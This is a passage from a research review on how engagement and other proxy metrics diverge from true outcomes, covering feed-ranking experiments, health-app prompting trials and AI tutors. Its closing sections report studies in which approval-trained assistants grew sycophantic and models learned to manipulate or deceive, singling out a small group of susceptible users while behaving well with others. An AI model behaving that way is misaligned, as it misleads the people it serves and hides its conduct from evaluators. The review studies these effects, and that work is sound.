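| Third single metric | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Experts had picked all three single metrics as relevant to long-term user satisfaction, yet the third was nearly useless. Even the winning proxy, with a correlation of 0.30, accounts for only about 9% of the variation in true long-term effects. If effects are normally distributed around zero, as the model assumes, the proxy would have the same sign as the true effect in about 60% of tests, compared with 50% by chance. Many of those effects are close to zero, where the wrong sign matters little, and the proxy score shows that agreement is better where both results are clear.

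*The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) complicates the case for removing shared noise. Provenzano, who works for the online retailer Zalando, examined 262 experiments on one consumer platform and ranked 69 candidate proxies for profit. Only about a tenth of the variation in measured profit effects was real. Proxies whose noise was correlated with profit's noise also tended to have true effects that were correlated with profit's true effects. The rank correlation was 0.65, using separate halves of the customers to keep shared noise out of the comparison.

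An example from the paper shows why subtracting the noise can then do harm. Proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the outcome and proxy B has 0.8, while the noise adds 1.0 for A and 0.4 for B. The uncorrected figures are therefore 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the noise exactly gives the right values but narrows the gap to 0.2. The uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same, so the company would need sixteen times as many experiments to rank A first as reliably as it could with the uncorrected figures.

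In simulations that Provenzano fitted to the archive, the uncorrected ranking put two proxies in the right order 82% of the time. The figure was 73% for the Netflix method's slope, 64% for the most aggressive correction, and 85% for a mild correction for noise in the proxy alone. The pattern was similar in real experiments not used in the ranking, though none of the differences from the uncorrected ranking was statistically significant.

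Despite this result, the naive estimate still fails in the headline example, where noise pushes it in the wrong direction and ranking proxies by it would favour the most harmful one. Bibaut and colleagues used such a case to motivate their correction, which Provenzano agrees improves estimates of the covariance itself. A company can use the split into halves to check whether it has this problem. Provenzano also found that launch decisions should be scored on different customers from those used to make them. Using the same customers for both made the uncorrected ranking look more than twice as good, with a score of 0.56 instead of 0.25.

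### Advertising load and slow learning

Even measuring the outcome itself can mislead if it is done too early. A website that shows more advertisements earns more immediately, but its users may gradually learn to ignore them, which researchers call ad blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang studied this on Google Search in *Focusing on the Long-Term* (2015). According to a summary by Sigerson and colleagues, the effects of a change in advertising load followed an exponential curve that rose steeply and then levelled off, and users on mobile phones were still learning after many weeks.

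An invented site shows what such a curve can do to revenue. The site shows 20% more advertisements, and users' clicks per advertisement eventually fall by 25%, according to

fall after t days = 25% × (1 − e^(−t/60))

On day 14 the fall is about 5%, so revenue is 1.2 × 0.95, or 14% above its old level. The gain disappears around day 66, and after a year revenue is 10% below its old level. A two-week test would show only the gain, and adding users would make the 14% estimate more precise but would not show the later loss. At Pandora, some effects after one year were more than double those at two months, so even a two-month test can be too short.

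A company can fit a curve like this to a few long experiments and use it to adjust the results of short ones. But the curve describes how people respond to one kind of change, and there is no reason to expect them to tire of autoplay or misleading headlines at the same rate as they learn to ignore advertisements.

### Unrecorded outcomes and unfamiliar changes

All tests on logs and past experiments compare a proxy with something a company has already recorded, usually retention or revenue. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimate that replacing Netflix's recommender with one based on popularity would reduce engagement by 12%. They treat engagement as a strong proxy for the recommender's value to the firm, because it correlates with satisfaction and retention, but decline to make precise claims about the recommender's value to users.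 That caution is justified, because retention also includes people who return out of a habit they would rather not have.

These tests also depend on future experiments resembling past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that each new experiment comes from the same population as the old ones. They call this a strong assumption but consider it reasonable for their own tests. Sigerson and colleagues advise caution when a company launches a new product or radically changes an existing one. Provenzano's rankings transferred unevenly between two parts of the same platform.

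Using the proxy to make decisions can make the archive of past experiments out of date, an instance of Goodhart's law. Once return visits become the launch metric, engineers will aim new changes at them, and some will discover that sending many vague notifications brings people back faster than improving the product does. The company therefore has to keep running some experiments long enough to measure the outcome and check whether return visits still correlate with it. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for these longer experiments.

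## Randomised experiments on live feeds

Companies run most of the experiments on live feeds and publish few of them. Since 2020, academic researchers have run several of their own, either with a platform's help or with browser extensions that reorder a feed after the platform has sent it. Because users are assigned to feeds at random, a hidden common cause such as satisfaction cannot explain a difference between the groups. Most of these researchers set out to study politics. They usually recorded engagement too, but fewer asked whether users were more satisfied, so the experiments provide more evidence about political effects than about whether a feed serves its users.

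### Turning the ranking off and on

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a reverse-chronological feed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) that these users were less active and spent substantially less time on both platforms than users who kept the normal ranking. They saw more political posts and more untrustworthy content, but on Facebook they saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs.

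None of this detectably changed polarisation or political attitudes. The same collaboration also showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources and, in a separate experiment, fewer reshared posts. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that attitudes did not change in those experiments either. This report does not treat the lack of change as a divergence, because Facebook does not rank posts to change opinions. But it is evidence against the idea that people's political views would soften within one campaign if Facebook stopped ranking by engagement.

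However, during part of the study, after the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* argues that Guess and colleagues did not take these changes into account. The ranked feed contained less misinformation than usual during that period, which would make the chronological feed look worse by comparison.

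A ranking's effects may also last after it is switched off, so an experiment that only switches it off can miss them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching the algorithm both on and off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned US users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter of the participants had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the algorithm was new to them.

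The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first two figures in the middle column are statistically significant. People who were switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and became somewhat more conservative on matters such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. They reported no better well-being, so the extra engagement came with no detectable benefit. However, seven weeks of one app may be too little to affect life satisfaction.

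Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users who were new to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feeds after a return to chronological order. Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were already different, perhaps because they like to be in control. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but this adjustment could not account for unrecorded traits.

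Experiments in which people leave a platform fit the first explanation, since leaving removes the followed accounts too. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 study. A similar study in 2020 found fewer net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold set in advance.

### What engagement ranking adds to a feed

Posts in X's algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed showed posts from news organisations 58% less often, those from political activists 27% more often and those from entertainment accounts 21% more often. It is hard to say how much of this comes from ranking by engagement, because X's algorithm also adds posts from accounts users don't follow and reflects the company's other aims.

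Researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Chicago got round this by writing the algorithms themselves. They used Bluesky, a network whose open design lets outsiders supply the feed. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how they assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 US election:

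- an engagement-based feed that imitated those of X and Meta;
- a reverse-chronological feed;
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which ranked very frequent posters and toxic posts lower and constructive posts higher.

The engagement-based feed amplified moral outrage and political content the most. It contained roughly 37% more of these than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards, so a test that ended on election day would have measured less than half of the later effect.

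People on the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts, which the researchers had not expected. Although the algorithm aimed at engagement, these people did not post, like or share significantly more than people on the other feeds. The researchers' predictions may have been cruder than a large company's, and the feed could have changed time spent without changing posting or liking.

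After the election, people on the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people on the engagement-based feed did. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) presents this as a hopeful sign for less hostile feeds. The result is encouraging, but the difference appeared in only one part of the study, and Bluesky's users lean left. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected.

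### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed one aspect of the ranking, whereas replacing a whole ranking changes many at once. Their browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which checked for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. They classed a political post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. These posts made up about 11% of the average feed.

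In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. Each experiment lasted ten days, with no changes to the feed for the first three, and the two had 1,256 participants in total. The results below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). Warmth, anger and sadness are on scales from 0 to 100.

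| Compared with an unchanged feed | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Share of posts liked | 4.2% instead of 5.0% | 5.5% instead of 4.5% |
| Share of posts reshared | 0.46% instead of 0.74% | 1.07% instead of 0.52% |

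The effects on warmth and emotion are statistically significant, but the effects on likes and reshares are not. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, which makes it unlikely that many were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect on engagement is probably small, but their figures leave room for doubt. All four differences point towards higher engagement when feeds contain more hostility, and the rate of resharing doubled in one of the experiments. A doubling would matter a great deal to a company if it were real, but with a few hundred people in each group, a handful of keen resharers could produce one by chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hostile posts make people angrier, but weak evidence that a company could demote them without reducing engagement.

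### When time, experience and polarisation move separately

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether effects of this kind last and whether they hold on other platforms. It was a competition for new ranking algorithms, and Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran three of the entries alongside two rankings of their own. Their extension changed the desktop feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 people over six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings. The five alternatives were:

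- Uprank Bridging, which moves up posts that a classifier rates as compassionate, curious or well reasoned;
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which also moves down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage;
- Challenging Stereotypes, which replaces political posts with ones in which liberals side with typically conservative views, or the reverse;
- Diverse Approval, which replaces posts on public affairs with others that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to value;
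- Add News, which inserts stories from 95 credible outlets, on topics that suit the reader, until they make up as much as 15% of the feed.

On average, the five new rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 49th percentile. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

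The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the others in the study. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and polarisation passed only the 5% significance threshold, while the increase in time on X and the drop in reported experience passed the stricter 1% threshold. The estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, but the rankings share one control group, and an unusually polarised control group would push all five estimates the same way. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues is better support because it comes from different participants.

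Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. If X's ranking had already maximised the time people spent there, outsiders with a browser extension should not have been able to increase it. Stray and colleagues conclude that one cannot assume every platform has reached the point where any social benefit loses it business. That seems right for X in the winter of 2024–25, but they measured only desktop use, so some of the extra seconds may have replaced time people would have spent on X on their phones.

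Meanwhile, people's reported experience of social media got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. On X, a team that judged these rankings by time spent or by polarisation would have kept them, but a team that judged them by users' reported experience would have rejected them.

The effects behind these averages differed greatly between rankings. "Add News" reduced polarisation the most, by 0.044 standard deviations, but worsened reported experience by 0.068. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news is unpleasant to read, and that stories from unfamiliar sources may have replaced posts people valued. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarisation almost as much, by 0.042, without significantly worsening experience.

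Add News also failed at its own purpose, which was to improve people's knowledge of current affairs. The extension increased the amount of reliable news in the feed, a sensible proxy for that knowledge, but tests of news knowledge showed no significant improvement. Perhaps people scrolled past the stories or already knew what was in them.

### A claim that engagement and satisfaction fall together

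Engagement and satisfaction do not always diverge. On 10 September 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told a press briefing in Australia that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores also drop steeply. He explained that companies, brands and publishers overwhelm such a feed (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*).

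This is a company's claim, and he made it while Australia was considering a law that would require platforms to let users switch the ranking off. Constantin's report doesn't give the sample, length or satisfaction scores of the test behind it. She objects that supporters of the law regard time on the platform as the harm, so they want engagement to fall. That is a fair answer to the 50% figure but not to the claim about satisfaction, because people lose something by switching to the chronological feed if they like it less.

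Mosseri's claim is plausible, because a ranking that predicts likes will remove many posts that nobody would want. But he compares only two feeds. Suppose a chronological feed scores 50 for engagement and 4 out of 10 for satisfaction, Instagram's ranking scores 100 and 6, and a ranking that gave more weight to survey answers would score 85 and 8. Mosseri would be right about the first two feeds, but Instagram's users would still be less satisfied than they could be, because the company had optimised for engagement.

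Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care on 25 November 2026, and the law takes effect after a year (*Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content*, 2026). The final votes were 36 to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives (Biometric Update, *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*). Companies that break the law face fines of up to 5% of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is higher. Platforms will have to notify new and existing users and ask them to choose either a feed of accounts they follow or an algorithmic feed as their default (Channel 4 News, *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?*, 2026).

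The law alone will not show who was right about satisfaction. In a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, cited in The Straits Times' *The algorithms powering our social feeds*, only one in five said they would switch personalised recommendations off. Those who do will differ from those who don't, as on X, where users of the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in hard news than other users. A platform could get a fair comparison by randomising which option its notification lists first, because the order would sway some people's choice for reasons unrelated to their tastes.

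### Why a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline

The chronological feed, which researchers often use as a stand-in for no algorithm, is itself a ranking that favours whoever posts most. Suppose someone follows 50 friends who each post every other day and ten brands that each post 15 times a day. The friends produce 25 posts a day and the brands 150, so if this person reads 30 posts, about four will come from friends. An algorithm that only limited each account to one post a day would raise that to about 21, because brands would then produce just ten of the day's 35 posts.

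A ranking algorithm also affects the chronological feed that replaces it. Constantin argues that professional accounts post so often because Instagram's ranking rewarded it, and that they will not stop when one user switches the ranking off. The algorithm changes which accounts people follow, too. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds their participants saw or would have seen, and found 60% more posts by conservative accounts in the feeds of people newly assigned to the algorithm than in those of people who had stayed off it.

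This matters for interpreting audits because the accounts someone follows depend partly on what the algorithm has shown them, as well as on what they want.

For these reasons, comparing an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one does not measure the effect of engagement ranking alone. Comparing two rankings of the same posts, as in the experiments with hostile posts, measures the effect of ranking more cleanly, but only for the specific change tested.

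### What changes when everyone gets the new ranking

All of these experiments randomised individuals, so they measured what happens when one person's feed changes and the rest of the platform stays the same. Writers have no reason to adapt to such a small change. Suppose a writer of hostile posts has 200,000 readers, and 20 of them are in a trial that halves the reach of such posts. The writer loses ten readers and won't notice, but would lose 100,000 if the platform adopted the same ranking for everyone, and would then probably change what they post.

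Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had become less polarised went on to like and share less polarising content. If a whole platform changed its feeds, this would improve what other users see too. In a trial, most of the participants' friends are not enrolled, so participants get little of this benefit.

Stray and colleagues therefore expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarisation by more than they measured. They may be right, but authors could also respond by investing in whatever tricks the ranking rewards, as creators did in the model where they compete for recommendations. If a classifier promoted posts that sound compassionate, some authors would learn to phrase the same attacks in compassionate language, and the classifier would identify compassionate posts less accurately than it did during the trial. No experiment on individuals can show which response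 would be stronger.

Randomising whole countries or language communities would expose authors to the new ranking along with their readers. But a trial with 40 communities has only 20 on each side, however many millions of people live in them, and could easily miss an effect as small as the ones in these studies. Many authors also write for several communities at once, so their readers could be split between the two rankings.

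### Short trials and slow effects

Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw more hostile posts were angrier and sadder while scrolling. In a follow-up survey only a day after the experiment ended, the groups no longer differed significantly in the emotions they reported for the previous week, but the change in warmth towards the other party remained.

Both teams convert their results into years of rising hostility in the United States, about three years for a week of fewer hostile posts and two and a half for six months of the new rankings. The conversion gives a sense of the effect's size but can mislead about how it builds over time. The effect probably arrives early and then levels off. If one week's effect had built up steadily, six months would have raised warmth by more than 50 points, but in the longer experiment the whole gap between the parties shrank by 1.5. Nobody has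 shown that the effect outlasts the changed feed, since participants in the longer experiment still had the extension when they answered the final survey.

Six months is long for a trial in this field. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so they believe they measured the settled effect. Some consequences take longer to appear, though, and a six-month trial might have missed the eventual fall in activity in the Facebook experiment that removed quality terms from the ranking. Long trials also lose participants. Stray and colleagues had 5,700 responses to their survey before the election and 3,739 to the last one. They found no sign that those who left were different, but people whose feeds have become slightly worse may gradually stop using the platform and so drop out of the study.

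## Trials in health, teaching and conversational assistants

The target outcome is easier to measure in health and teaching than for feeds, where people disagree about which of the reader's preferences should count. Researchers can count someone's steps weeks after a prompt, or set pupils an exam without the software that helped them practise. Conversational assistants are harder to assess, because developers often train them on approval, and a bad answer can please the person who asked for it.

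### Prompts that aim at the next half hour

Some health apps send a prompt when the time, the weather or the person's recent activity suggests that it will help. Researchers call this a just-in-time adaptive intervention. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intervention's distal outcome, a long-term result such as heart health, from its proximal outcomes, the short-term results through which the designers hope to achieve the distal one. A walk soon after a prompt is a proximal outcome. It is a more promising proxy than a click because walking is part of the exercise the designers want to encourage.

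To learn which prompts work, researchers run micro-randomised trials, in which an app randomly chooses what to send a person each time it could send a prompt. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports such a trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. Up to five times a day for six weeks, the app randomly sent each of 44 adults a suggestion to walk, a suggestion to break up a period of sitting, or nothing. The researchers counted each person's steps in the 30 minutes after each choice.

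| Compared with no suggestion | Average over six weeks | At the start |
|---|---|---|
| Either suggestion | +14% (35 steps) | +66% (167 steps) |
| Suggestion to walk | +24% (59 steps) | +107% (271 steps) |
| Suggestion to break up sitting | No detectable effect | – |

The average effect of 14% narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the effect declined steeply over time. It started at 167 steps and averaged 35. If it fell exponentially, it would have halved about every six days. If it fell in a straight line, a suggestion would have reduced walking by almost 100 steps by the end. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* reports that motivational texts in DIAMANTE, a six-week study of students, also raised daily steps, but by less as time went on.

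Qian and colleagues give two reasons to expect such a decline. People stop noticing a repeated notification (habituation), and they may disengage from an app whose interruptions have become a burden. A prompt can therefore raise steps in the next half hour while making later prompts less effective. An app that maximised steps in each half hour separately would ignore the effect on later prompts and send too many.

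The half-hour step count can also rise without any extra exercise. Five 30-minute periods cover only two and a half hours of the day, so someone who takes their evening walk earlier, just after a prompt, raises the count without walking more that day.

*Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) used the same trial to estimate how sending a suggestion during the first five weeks changed activity in the sixth. It found an increase of 69, apparently in steps per day, with a 95% confidence interval from −107 to 245. That range includes a gain, no effect and a loss, so the result doesn't rule out a lasting benefit. An extra 69 steps a day from one suggestion would matter more than the 35 steps it added immediately. The analysis also suggests that prompts early in the study may have increased activity in week six more than later ones did, despite the longer gap.

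*Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (2025), which analyses the same trial, describes average daily steps in week six as a proxy for lasting habits. The trial was still running that week, so the step counts don't measure how much people walk once the prompts stop.

### Adding later costs to the reward

The next version of HeartSteps used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually favours those that bring higher rewards. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues designed it for a 90-day trial with people with slightly raised blood pressure (*Personalized HeartSteps*, 2019). The reward was the logarithm of the step count in the 30 minutes after each action, so going from 100 steps to 200 counted as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

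To account for burden, Liao and colleagues kept a running "dosage" of recent suggestions:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision

If the app sends a suggestion at every decision, the dosage rises towards 20. If it then stops, the dosage halves in 13 or 14 decisions, or less than three days. The algorithm estimates how much a suggestion would reduce later rewards at the current dosage, and the probability of sending one depends on how likely the immediate benefit is to exceed that reduction.

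This makes the algorithm account for later rewards, but those rewards are still half-hour step counts. Later work on HeartSteps changes the reward itself. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025), the reward is the user's commitment to being active on each day, and the half-hour count is an intermediate outcome. Measuring something closer to the target can itself put the user off. In some of the paper's simulations, an algorithm that learned when to measure did worse at first than one that never measured, though its rewards grew faster later on.

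*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) lists later step counts, how people feel about exercise, and engagement with the app as possible rewards for HeartSteps. Rewarding engagement would create the same problem as in the feed, since a person can open a walking app often and walk very little.

Designers could also skip the proximal reward and choose rules by their effect on the distal outcome. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (2026) develops a method for doing so. It notes that designers who take the usual approach of adding up near-term rewards must choose a discount rate (the weight of later rewards relative to immediate ones), and that designers of health apps have little evidence for choosing one.

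### The cost formula in Oralytics

Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease. Twice a day, its algorithm decides whether to send a prompt encouraging good brushing, and a toothbrush with sensors records the brushing. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines brushing quality, Q, as the seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, capped at 180. Dentists recommend 120 seconds of brushing, and the cap keeps the algorithm from encouraging people to brush too much.

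The algorithm does not learn from Q alone. Its reward is

R = Q − C

where C is the cost of burdening the user. C is 0 if the app sends no prompt. If it sends one,

C = ξ₁ × [recent brushing above 111 and recent prompts above 0.5] + ξ₂ × [recent prompts above 0.8]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. "Recent brushing" is average brushing quality over the past week, and "recent prompts" is the share of occasions on which the app sent a prompt. Both averages give more weight to the latest days. Trella and colleagues planned to set ξ₁ and ξ₂ to 100 each. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) gives the same formula for the reward in the trial. The table applies this formula with the planned values.

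| Recent brushing quality | Recent prompts | Cost of another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 60% | 0 |
| 120 seconds | 60% | 100 |
| 60 seconds | 90% | 100 |
| 120 seconds | 90% | 200 |

Someone who reliably scores 120 can gain at most 60 before reaching the maximum. Once that person has received prompts on more than half of recent occasions, another prompt incurs a penalty of 100, which exceeds any possible gain. A poor brusher prompted equally often incurs no penalty, because the designers thought people who already brush well would find prompts annoying sooner.

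The designers trained the algorithm on R, a deliberately altered objective, but judged it by total brushing quality, Q. They expected training on R to produce better brushing than training on Q, because their simple algorithm could not otherwise account for delayed effects. In their simulations, the version with no cost term did worst in every setting they tried.

That result depends heavily on the simulation's design, because the simulated users became less responsive to prompts under the same conditions that trigger the cost term in the formula. The underlying data came from 13 people who had never received a prompt, so the data contained no information about burden. The simulations show that the cost term helps if burden works as the designers assumed.

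### What happened in the Oralytics trial

Between September 2023 and July 2024, 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles used Oralytics for 70 days each. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked whether the algorithm's apparent learning was real by rerunning the trial in simulations where prompts had no effect. They concluded that it had correctly learned to predict a benefit in some situations, such as evenings when a person had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that prompts did not help engaged people who already brushed almost ideally in the mornings. A third apparent pattern, for poor brushers in the mornings, was probably due to chance. The paper leaves the main analysis of health effects to separate work.

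Two years later, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a simpler fault. The app timed its prompts by the brushing times that participants had reported before the trial, and never updated them. The study divided each day into a morning and an evening period and found 3,319 periods with a prompt. Participants brushed in 1,808 of these, but in 47.6% of those cases they brushed before the prompt. On these figures, only about 29% of all prompts came before any brushing in the same period. In those cases, participants brushed an average of 2.2 hours after the prompt.

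A late prompt cannot improve brushing that has already happened, but the algorithm counted that brushing as a result of the prompt. If a timely prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing and almost half of prompts are late, prompts will appear to add about 5 seconds on average. The algorithm would underestimate the value of a well-timed prompt, and changing the burden formula would not correct that.

Gullapalli and colleagues propose predicting each person's next brushing time from recent records of their brushing. In both past data and simulations, these predictions matched prompts to brushing better than the times people had reported. They are now testing the method in a randomised trial, and preliminary results point the same way.

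Better brushing is still only a proxy for healthier teeth. Contemporary Pediatrics (2025) reports a trial by Borrelli and colleagues in which parents of patients at children's clinics received text messages about oral health. Over 24 months, their odds of using fluoride toothpaste were 46% higher than in the comparison group, and the parents brushed their own teeth more. The texts had no effect on the growth of tooth decay in the children, the trial's primary outcome. An app that used brushing habits as its launch metric would have kept the messages. The changes in behaviour may have been too small to prevent decay, or two years may have been too short to see a difference.

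### Practice scores that include the tutor's work

In teaching, the proxy and the outcome can diverge within a single school term. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of two chatbots based on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in the ninth to eleventh grades of a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, others used GPT Tutor, which gave hints without revealing the answer, and a control group practised without a chatbot. All the pupils then took a test without a chatbot.

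The table sets the control group's results at 100, using the percentages in KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

| Group | Problems solved in practice | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | About 100 |

Practice scores correctly rank GPT Tutor above GPT Base, so a developer choosing only between the two chatbots could have relied on them. But they also rank GPT Base above having no chatbot, although pupils who used it did 17% worse in the test. GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented that loss, but its 127% gain in practice scores came with no detectable gain in learning. Both chatbots therefore produced a divergence as this report defines it.

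This is probably because a pupil's practice score with a chatbot combines the pupil's work with the chatbot's. For example, a pupil might reason through 10 of 20 problems correctly without help. With GPT Base, the same pupil might hand in 15 correct answers but copy 9 of them, reasoning through only 6. The score would rise by half, while the amount of useful practice would fall by 40%. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working paper from the same trial, suggests that pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch".

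Pupils who solve more problems on their own tend to know more, so a school might reasonably have trusted practice scores before chatbots. But a chatbot changes the score directly, so the score no longer meets the condition that a surrogate must capture the whole effect of a change on the outcome. This is causal Goodhart, as with the comment box that opens by itself.

Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that pupils who used AI were overly optimistic about their learning, even the high achievers, so asking them would not have corrected the error. A tutoring company that replaced practice scores with satisfaction ratings might therefore still have kept GPT Base.

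The trial is a limited guide to current tutors. It tested 2023 models on a small part of one year's maths, and pupils who used a chatbot for longer might learn to use it better or come to depend on it more. The title of a more recent paper, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), states a similar conclusion, so the problem did not end with the older models.

A tutoring app could get a better objective by switching off its help for some problems and scoring the unaided answers. If it did this for one problem in five, a pupil who practised 100 problems would give 20 unaided answers. That is enough to compare versions of the app across a few thousand pupils, but not to judge one pupil precisely. The unaided problems would probably lower the app's average practice score, so a company that still used that score to decide which versions to launch would probably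 remove them.

### From approval to training reward

Users of a chat assistant can often mark an answer with a thumbs up or down, and companies also pay people to compare answers. Developers turn these judgements into a reward, either directly or through a reward model trained on them. During training, the assistant produces many answers, and the training method makes those with higher rewards more likely, while a penalty discourages the assistant from departing far from its original behaviour.

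A small preference for flattery can grow considerably in this process. Suppose an assistant flatters in 10% of its answers, and users approve of 70% of the flattering answers and 60% of the frank ones. With the usual form of penalty, training that fully maximises approval minus the penalty gives

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(difference in approval / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The difference in approval is 0.1. If β is 0.05, the share of flattering answers rises from 10% to 45%. If β is 0.02, it rises to 94%. No user has to like flattery very much for this to happen. It takes only a slight average preference and a weak penalty, and OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because it had become too flattering.

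People seem to prefer assistants that flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant. Those who talked to a flattering assistant became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

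The assistants were assigned at random, so the two groups should on average have been equally right about their conflicts, even if some people in them deserved support. The difference in conviction therefore came from the assistants' answers, not the facts of the quarrels. It is less clear how long the effect lasts, or whether people who said they were unwilling to apologise went on to behave that way.

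The result weakens the case for judging assistants by surveys and return visits, which work better as remedies for impulsive clicks in feeds. An A/B test that measured ratings, trust and intention to return would have favoured the flattering assistant on all three.

### When only a few users are susceptible

Average approval can hide how a system treats a minority of its users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to get positive feedback through manipulation or deception. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

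An invented example shows why approval rewards this. Suppose 60% of all users approve of an honest answer, while 90% of susceptible users but only 20% of others approve of a manipulative one.

| Behaviour | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 60.0% |
| Manipulative with everyone | 21.4% |
| Manipulative with the susceptible 2% only | 60.6% |

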